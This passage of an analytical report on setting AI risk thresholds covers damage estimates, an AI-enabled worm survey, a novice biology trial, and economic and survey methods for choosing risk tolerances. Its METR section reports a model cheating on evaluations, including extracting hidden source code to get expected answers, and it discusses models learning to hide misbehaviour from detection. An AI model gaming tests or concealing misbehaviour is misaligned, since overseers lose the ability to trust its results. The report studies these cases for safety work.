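Suppose that, without AI, an attack most likely costs $10 million but could cost anything from $5 million to $100 million. The average is then $24 million. If the estimator thinks AI raises the most likely cost to $12 million but gives a narrower range of $8 million to $20 million, the average falls to $13 million. The risk seems to have nearly halved even though the most likely cost rose.

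Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They also report the expected damage per year, while most risk tolerances have to be compared with the chance of a loss above a certain size. They acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer an estimate of that chance, and that experts find it hard to judge how likely extreme losses are.

### From a capability to billions of dollars

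Another way to narrow the gap is to start from a capability closer to the harm. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, study malware that spreads by itself and destroys data. They argue that the hard part of making such a worm is developing an "elite exploit", which takes control of widely used software without anyone clicking on anything.

In April 2017 a group leaked elite exploits developed by the US National Security Agency. Within two months attackers had used them in two worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, which caused roughly $1 billion and $10 billion of damage by Halstead and Righetti's estimates. This was only one leak, but it suggests that some people will use such a capability quickly once they have it.

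Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and forecasters with good track records, and received 17 to 21 responses in each round. Respondents compared a world where AI stopped improving with one where a study found that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months. They assumed that the AI model had no safeguards and that anyone could download it.

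The risk model's estimate of the extra damage from the first major worm was about $1 billion to $10 billion a year. When respondents estimated the risk directly, their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. A company could compare this second estimate with its risk tolerance because it includes a probability, a severity and a period.

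Respondents broadly agreed on the size of the risk but disagreed considerably about the factors behind it, such as how willing states would be to launch a worm. They had all read an earlier version of the report, which may have made their overall estimates more similar.

The survey also shows how quickly estimates can become outdated. The median expert thought AI would reach this level of capability in 2031, and the median forecaster said 2029. Then Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, which was much better at writing exploits than earlier models. Halstead and Righetti now think both forecasts look too late, and they can't rule out that an unprotected model as good as Mythos would already have reached this level. The estimate of damage could still be right, since the mistake was about timing, but the mistake is a reason to give wide ranges.

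Some of the uncertainty about harm has nothing to do with AI. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) try to derive common thresholds for all companies from expected harm. They start with an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. If an AI model raised the total by 1%, the extra damage could be anywhere from $1 billion to $10 billion a year, and no test of the model would narrow that range. Their other inputs are their own illustrative guesses. For biological weapons, they judged the evidence too weak to support any numerical threshold.

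### A laboratory trial with novices

The best experimental evidence comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants tried to teach themselves five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but nobody showed them how to do the tasks. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

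Three of the tasks made up the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

The trial is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people finished. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The researchers planned the trial assuming success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

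A later analysis pooled data from all five tasks and estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. It estimated an uplift of 1.32 times for the core sequence, with a similarly wide interval. Multiplying 1.4 by itself for each task in the sequence would be wrong, and would give nearly threefold uplift over three tasks. People with AI also tended to get further before they got stuck, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

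By early 2025, the best AI models had already outscored expert virologists on the virology test in xAI's draft framework. The trial used newer models, which the researchers chose partly for their scores on written biology tests. Anyone who took those scores to mean that a beginner with AI could do an expert's laboratory work would have expected far more than four successes.

Hong and colleagues suggest some reasons for the gap. Experts write the test questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. The models often got DNA sequences and materials wrong in one of the core tasks. Laboratory work also depends on skills that are easier to learn by watching someone, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

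The trial is also a rare chance to check experts' estimates against results. In a companion study, specialists and forecasters predicted that 27% of people with AI and 12% of those without would complete the core sequence. The forecast for the AI group was five times too high, but the predicted ratio between the groups, 2.25, was within the trial's confidence interval. A risk model needs estimates of both how hard the work is and how much AI helps. The forecasters clearly underestimated the difficulty, but we can't tell from the trial whether they were wrong about AI's effect.

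The trial provides even less evidence about later models. It began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which were already old when the results came out in February 2026. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of 2026 models. People may also have become better at using AI, and some now have tools built for biology. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. But the trial also supplied a laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

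So a developer could reasonably use the trial to argue that mid-2025 models probably didn't make beginners ten times as likely to succeed at such tasks, but not to show that a 2026 model with a much higher score is safe.

### When the score itself is uncertain

All these estimates take the test result as given, but sometimes testers can't agree on a single result. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model can complete half the time. In June, METR (2026) published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They differ because the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

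| How METR treats cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for measuring how well a model does a task within the rules. A criminal wouldn't care about the rules, so there is reason to count at least some of the cheating as success. But a model can exploit a bug in a badly protected test without being able to do the work, so the highest figure may reflect the test's flaws more than the model's ability.

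The choice of method could easily determine whether a model crosses a threshold. METR's sample framework sets its threshold for automating AI research at 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would be well below 40 hours by the first method and well above it by the second, though the comparison is rough because the time horizon covers software tasks more broadly. A developer that could pick the method after seeing the results could decide whether its own model passes, much as JPMorgan got back under its limit with a new VaR model. A policy therefore needs to specify the scoring rules when it sets the threshold.

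METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded, from the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other test scores that OpenAI supplied, that the model couldn't fully automate AI research and hadn't reached OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. The conclusion may well be right, but relying on OpenAI's scores makes it less independent of the developer. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication. METR says that this review didn't change its conclusions, and that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

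A wide range becomes a problem when the threshold falls inside it. When METR tested an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. That range is wide, but a developer with a 40-hour threshold could have made the same decision anywhere within it, because all of it is far below 40 hours.

GPT-5.6 Sol also shows that people may not know whether a change in an indicator is good news. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model's misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might be *more* worried, since the models could have learned to hide it. A model could meet a limit on observed misbehaviour, like xAI's limit on MASK, either by behaving better or by getting better at avoiding detection.

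### Evidence from real misuse

The most direct check would be to compare models' test scores with the harm that followed their release. No published study appears to have done this. The comparison would be difficult because an investigator would have to find out which AI model an attacker used and whether the attack would have worked without it.

The closest work comes from companies that can observe some of the misuse. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses real attacks that Anthropic investigated over a year. It classifies them using MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attackers' methods that SaferAI also used for its risk models. The results challenge the assumption that attackers are more dangerous if they are more technically sophisticated or use more techniques. If that holds more widely, risk models that group attackers by skill may need different categories.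 However, Anthropic can only analyse the misuse it detects, and careful attackers are probably harder to detect.

Insurers have data on actual losses. Resilience's *AI is reshaping cyber risk* (2026) reports on claims from the first half of the year and traces losses mainly to human error. Known software flaws were the largest technical cause, at 7.0% of losses. This might suggest that a model's ability to find new flaws isn't yet what costs companies most. But Resilience sells cyber insurance, and its customers may not be typical. AI could also be helping criminals exploit known flaws faster, which wouldn't show up as a separate cause.

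Data on how people use a model can make some test scores more informative. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), for example, weights failure rates on safety tests by how often users make each kind of request. Refusal rates for sexual content and for violence or extremism were similar on the benchmark, but estimated exposure to sexual content was about ten times higher because users asked for it more. Weighting by usage works well for common harms but helps less with a rare catastrophe, where one successful request could matter more than a million others.

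*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) recommends combining test scores, experts' estimates, incident reports and the results of deliberate attempts to misuse a model. Even data on ordinary attacks could be valuable. Suppose investigators recorded 100 attempts by gangs whose AI model could solve the 42-minute task, and the malware worked in 40 of them. If the attempts were independent, that result would be about 30 times as likely under Group A's average estimate as under Group B's. Such data is hard to get because attackers and victims rarely publicise failed attempts.

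### What to do when the estimate could be ten times too low

Until such data exist, developers have to set thresholds knowing that their risk estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten. In the invented cyber example, a company had a risk tolerance of 1% a year and safeguards that blocked 90% of attempts. It had to stop at a benchmark score of about 71%, where its experts put the chance of a loss per attempt at 0.5%.

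If the experts' estimates might be ten times too low, the company should stop at a score of 40%, where the experts estimate 0.05%, because the true figure could already be 0.5%.

| Possible error in the experts' estimate | Highest estimate the company can accept | Score at which it has to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times too high | 5% | 100% |
| None | 0.5% | 71% |
| Two times too low | 0.25% | 63% |
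| Ten times too low | 0.05% | 40% |

The first row assumes that the chance of a loss keeps growing at the same rate above a score of 80%. The tolerance is 1% a year in every row. A company that trusted its experts completely but had a tolerance of 0.1% would also stop at 40%, so outsiders who see only that threshold can't tell whether the company has an unusually low tolerance or unusually little trust in its experts.

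One response is a safety margin like the one in the EU code. A ten-point margin would again cover an error of only about 2.2-fold, and covering a tenfold error takes 31 points. Applying the margin is easy, but choosing it requires estimating how wrong the risk model might be.

The company could instead compare its tolerance with an upper-bound estimate of the risk. This makes the caution explicit, but the company has to decide how pessimistic to be. If each of the four factors in SaferAI's model could be three times too low, using the pessimistic value for all of them multiplies the risk by 81. If the errors are independent, they are unlikely to all be that large at once, and a ninefold increase in the risk would be about as cautious as a threefold increase in one factor (assuming lognormal errors, which are common for quantities that are multiplied together). If one mistake affects all four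 factors, such as misjudging what hacking puzzles show, the appropriate multiplier could be closer to 81.

An upper bound can also be too high to be useful. The top of METR's middle range for GPT-5.6 Sol is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Always acting on the highest conceivable value would mean treating that model as able to do almost anything. It would be better to choose a confidence level in advance, such as 95%, and collect more data when the resulting range is extremely wide.

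A third option is a threshold that triggers an investigation. At a score of 40%, the company could pay for a controlled experiment or a more realistic test. If the results showed that its experts' estimates were at most two times too low, it could raise the stopping point to 63% without accepting more risk. But an investigation doesn't reduce the risk while it is under way, and it may take months and give largely inconclusive results, as the biology trial did.

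The best policy is probably for the company to start investigating well before its best estimate of the risk reaches the tolerance, and to act on an upper-bound estimate until the evidence justifies a lower one. It would then have a good reason to pay for informative studies, since they could let it develop more capable models under the same tolerance. But it would sometimes hold back a safe model. If its experts had overestimated the risk tenfold, for instance, it would stop at 40% when it could have gone to 100%.

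## How a tolerance could be chosen, and what people say they accept

Most of the calculations about the invented cyber company used a tolerance of 1% a year. That figure could not have come from the company's tests or its experts' estimates. Researchers have looked for acceptable levels of risk by studying the dangers people already live with, asking people directly, calculating the economic value of a risk, and polling experts.

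### Inferring a tolerance from behaviour

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr assumed that society gradually finds an acceptable balance between the risks and benefits of a familiar technology. If so, accident statistics show what risks people will accept. He compared deaths per hour of exposure with the benefit in dollars for activities such as skiing, hunting, flying and using electricity. People seemed to accept roughly a thousand times more risk from activities they had chosen than from ones they hadn't.

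Most people would not have chosen the risk of an AI catastrophe, so Starr's result suggests a much stricter limit for AI than for driving. How strict depends on whether risks are compared per year or per hour of exposure. Suppose that driving for 300 hours a year carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, and a regulator wants AI to be a thousand times safer. Comparing yearly risks gives a limit of 1 in 10 million a year. Comparing hourly risks, as Starr did, gives a limit 29 times looser, about 1 in 340,000 a year, if AI endangers people day and night.

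Starr also counted about four deaths a year for each conventional power station of a million kilowatts, and used that rate as a benchmark for nuclear power. A nuclear plant that killed nobody for 999 years and then 4,000 people at once would just meet it. A count of deaths doesn't show whether people would find that as acceptable as four deaths every year.

A bigger problem is the assumption that people are content with the risks they live with. *Risk within Reason* argues that society overreacts to unlikely but vivid dangers, such as traces of carcinogens, and does too little about voluntary ones, such as driving and diet. If so, accident statistics reflect people's mistakes as well as their preferences. People may also live with a risk because they can't afford to avoid it, so staying in the lower streets of the town doesn't mean that someone has agreed to the floods.

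### Asking people directly

Researchers can also learn about preferences from surveys, as Otway and Cohen (1975) point out in *Revealed Preferences*, their comments on Starr's work. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, about 30 activities and technologies, from motorcycles and handguns to vaccinations and nuclear power. Participants judged each one's risks and benefits, and estimated how much riskier it could be, or how much safer it would have to be, to be acceptable. They also rated the risks on nine characteristics, such as whether people choose them, how well science understands them and how much people dread them.

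Participants thought most of the risks were too high, which is evidence against Starr's assumption that society had already found an acceptable balance. They would accept more risk from activities they considered more beneficial, but they were stricter about risks that were unfamiliar or that people dreaded.

An AI catastrophe would be unfamiliar, and many people would dread it, so they might want a stricter limit for it than for a familiar danger that kills as many people. The 1978 study can't show how much stricter, because its participants weren't a representative sample and they judged how much safer a technology should be, not what probability of disaster they would accept.

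The survey question "What chance of an AI catastrophe would you accept?" would be too vague, because it leaves out the period, the number of deaths and what people would get in return. Many respondents might answer "none", just as people who fly might say they accept no chance of a plane crash. It would be better to describe a specific harm and offer a choice, such as releasing a model now or waiting two years to halve the risk, because people choose between options and not between levels of risk alone.

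Researchers would also have to check whether respondents can tell small probabilities apart. They could ask a random half of the sample about a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year and the other half about 1 in 100,000. If 30% of each half found their risk acceptable, the survey would have measured a general attitude to AI rather than a tolerance. It might help to give everyone the chance of disaster over 50 years, which is 4.9% for the higher risk and 0.05% for the lower, although the way researchers present a risk can change the answers.

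### Calculating what faster growth is worth

Another approach is to work out a tolerance from how much people value money and staying alive. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how large a chance of human extinction would be worth taking for faster economic growth.

In Jones's simplest model, society chooses how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year raises consumption by about 10%, compared with the 2% a year Americans have been used to, but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones calls his yearly risk figures "completely made up", but they are still useful for seeing how people's preferences change the number of years chosen when the risk stays the same.

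Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. At first, a 1% chance of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so society should run the AI. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive is worth more. Society should stop running the AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the loss from the risk then equals the gain from growth.

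How soon they reach that point depends on the *curvature of utility*, written γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Let *c* be consumption as a multiple of today's level. On a scale where being dead counts as 0 and life today as 6, a person's yearly well-being is:

- 6 + ln *c* if γ is 1
- 7 − 1/*c* if γ is 2
- 6.5 − 1/(2*c*²) if γ is 3.

With a γ of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. With a γ of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and nobody's well-being can go above 7, however rich they become. Jones gets these results:

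| γ | Years to run the AI | Consumption afterwards | Total chance of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

Every row assumes the same growth and yearly risk. Someone with a γ of 1 should accept a one in three chance of extinction, while someone with a γ of 3 should accept no more than 2%. These two people could agree on every estimate and still disagree about what to do, like the two doctors who agreed on a patient's chance of illness.

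The decision still depends on the size of the risk. A yearly risk of 2% would be as bad as losing 12% of consumption from the start, and society should never switch the AI on, whatever its γ. The highest yearly risk at which it should switch the AI on is 10% divided by 6, or about 1.7%.

#### A one-off gamble

Jones's second model gives a tolerance directly. Society faces a single chance of extinction when it adopts the AI and, if it survives, gets faster growth for good. The largest risk worth taking is

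1 − (future welfare without the AI) / (future welfare with it).

With a γ of 2 and Jones's other assumptions, future welfare is 325 units without the AI and 341.7 with it, so the largest acceptable risk is 4.9%. He repeats the calculation for an AI that immediately makes consumption infinite, and for one that also halves the yearly death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
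|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2, infinite consumption adds little because it can only raise well-being from 6 to 7, and ordinary growth would have brought part of that gain anyway. Longer lives matter much more because each extra year adds to the total, however rich people already are.

The acceptable risk also depends on how much weight society gives to the future. If γ is 2 and the AI makes consumption infinite, Jones finds that giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy more of what society values. But if the AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because the benefit of longer lives counts for more.

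Few people would agree to a 91% chance of extinction, which points to a weakness in deriving a tolerance from a model. Jones finds it "unappealing" that, in his model, a γ of 1 or less means society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption, and he notes that economists mostly use higher values. But if people choose γ partly by whether the resulting tolerance looks reasonable, they can't then use γ to prove that the tolerance is right.

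The model is more useful for checking whether someone's views are consistent. A person who would accept a 20% chance of extinction for 10% growth alone, but also thinks being much richer would hardly improve their life, should probably change one of those views.

The value of a year of life is another weak point. Economists usually estimate it from small risks to individuals, such as the extra pay people want for dangerous jobs, so the calculation shares some problems with Starr's method. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people would see the two differently, which could justify a lower limit.

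Jones's figures also vary between versions. The 2023 paper puts the acceptable risk at 4 to 5% when γ is 2, but a later set of slides (Jones, 2025) puts it at 2% or less when γ is 2 or 3.

A risk that is worth taking may still be worth reducing. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates that avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person. In most of the scenarios Jones considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified, even if future generations are given no weight. A society that would accept a 4.9% risk when it had no safer option should therefore still be willing to pay a lot to reduce it.

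### What experts agree on

In autumn 2024, Schuett and colleagues invited 379 experts to take a survey, most of them from a network run by the OECD, an organisation of mainly wealthy countries. The 166 who took part could rate their agreement with 98 statements on a scale from −2 to 2. None of the statements was about what probability of harm they would accept, so the survey shows how experts think people should choose a tolerance but not what tolerance they would choose themselves.

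They weren't enthusiastic about any of the methods on offer:

| Basis for a risk threshold | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Expert opinion | 0.63 |
| Limits in other safety-critical industries | 0.61 |
| Weighing costs and benefits | 0.59 |
| Risks that people seem to accept in everyday life | −0.02 |

Respondents also tended to agree (0.82) that other industries' limits might not apply to AI, so their support for borrowing those limits was qualified.

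They agreed more about what form the limits should take. They wanted a level above which risk is unacceptable (1.25) and different thresholds for different harms, such as deaths and economic damage (1.22). They also supported a lower level below which developers need no further safeguards (0.91). Between the two levels, developers would have to keep reducing the risk unless the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit (0.90). Safety engineers call this keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. British nuclear regulation also has an upper and a lower level. Under such a rule, the town's council could not settle for a siren level of 5.0 metres merely because it met the 1% limit.

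Experts strongly agreed that if a model exceeds a risk threshold, the company should examine it further before release (average score 1.49). But they were divided on whether unreliable risk estimates are a reason not to use thresholds as a strict rule (average score 0).

People in the private sector supported deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds less than others did, averaging −0.08 compared with 0.70. Companies might have a reason to resist that link, but these averages could have come from groups as small as 12 and 33 people, so the difference is only suggestive. Schuett and colleagues warn that asking so many questions about thresholds may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

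They also ran a public consultation, in which 45 people answered open questions. Anyone could take part, but the participants included prominent AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Sara Hooker, and at least three had also taken the expert survey. The consultation was useful for collecting arguments, but it can't show what the public would accept.

### Criteria proposed for AI

In February 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* still listed the choice of acceptance criteria as an unsolved problem. It describes several methods from established standards, and each is awkward to apply to AI.

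One way to choose a tolerance is to ask how much risk an organisation can bear without endangering its own stability or long-term goals. This makes sense for a bank's trading losses but works badly for an AI developer, because much of the harm could fall on other people. If a company worth $100 billion caused a $1 trillion disaster, it could lose at most $100 billion, and others would bear the rest. Cost-benefit analysis can include their losses, but *Open Problems* considers it poorly suited to decisions with high uncertainty and harms that are hard to quantify.

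Another method is to compare a new system with what already exists. European transport regulation, for instance, requires a new system to be at least as safe as the current state of the art. Some AI developers instead measure how much risk a model adds to a baseline, such as their own previous model or a competitor's. If each new model is allowed to add 10% to the risk of the one before, the risk can be 2.6 times as high after ten models. To prevent this, a company would have to keep the baseline fixed or also limit the total risk.

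Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have proposed "intolerable risk thresholds" in eight areas. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) lists the areas as CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, model autonomy, persuasion and manipulation, deception, toxicity, discrimination, and socioeconomic disruption. It describes such a threshold as "a measurable point at which specific dangerous scenarios become possible".

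For weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, a threshold that gives no probability is a capability threshold rather than a risk tolerance. The same is true for persuasion and deception if the threshold concerns what a model can do.

The description fits discrimination and toxicity less well. These harms already happen, as Newman and colleagues note about discrimination, so the question is how much to accept. A limit on how many people an AI system may wrongly refuse a loan would be closer to a tolerance. *Open Problems* supports treating such harms differently, because tests of what a model can do don't reveal risks to fundamental rights. It also reports disagreement over whether those harms fit the language of risk management at all.

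### Who should decide

Newman and colleagues accept that developers' frameworks are a useful first step but object to companies deciding alone what is safe enough. Food and drug manufacturers aren't the sole judges of whether their products are safe. Google, however, chose its own threshold for dangerous cyber capabilities, judged whether its model had reached it and decided what to do next. Newman and colleagues want governments, universities and civil society groups to help set the thresholds as well as check them. They don't regard industry bodies as fully independent, because nearly all of those bodies' funding comes from the leading developers.

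The experts in Schuett and colleagues' survey were also against leaving the choice to companies:

| Who should set thresholds | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone | −1.43 |

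Respondents were worried about conflicts of interest (1.54) and thought that companies might play down risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold (1.44).

Companies know the most about their own models, so they are well placed to estimate risk, but this knowledge doesn't qualify them to decide how much risk other people should bear. Regulators have a better claim to decide, because they can enforce a limit and answer to elected governments. But a government may want its own country's AI industry to win, and people elsewhere would face the same catastrophe without a vote.

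The experts wanted input from the public (0.66), but much less than from academics and research institutions (1.43). Some argued that the public lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much. This objection is stronger when the public is asked to estimate a risk than when it is asked how much risk it would accept. A patient doesn't need to know how a blood thinner works to decide whether a bleed would be worse than a clot. She does need to understand the probabilities, so a panel of citizens with several days and access to experts would probably give more useful answers than a quick poll.

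Even a well-informed public would disagree, partly because some people have more to gain from growth. In Jones's first model, with a γ of 2, a person with average consumption should agree to start the AI only if the yearly risk of extinction is below 1.7%. For someone who consumes half as much, the limit is 4%, and for someone who consumes twice as much, it is about 0.8%. They can't each choose their own limit, because they would all face the same risk.

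The calculation also assumes that everyone's consumption grows by 10% a year. If only people who were already rich gained, the poorer person would have no reason to accept any added risk. A panel choosing a tolerance would therefore need to know who would benefit, and it might reasonably accept more risk if the people exposed to it were guaranteed a share of the gains.
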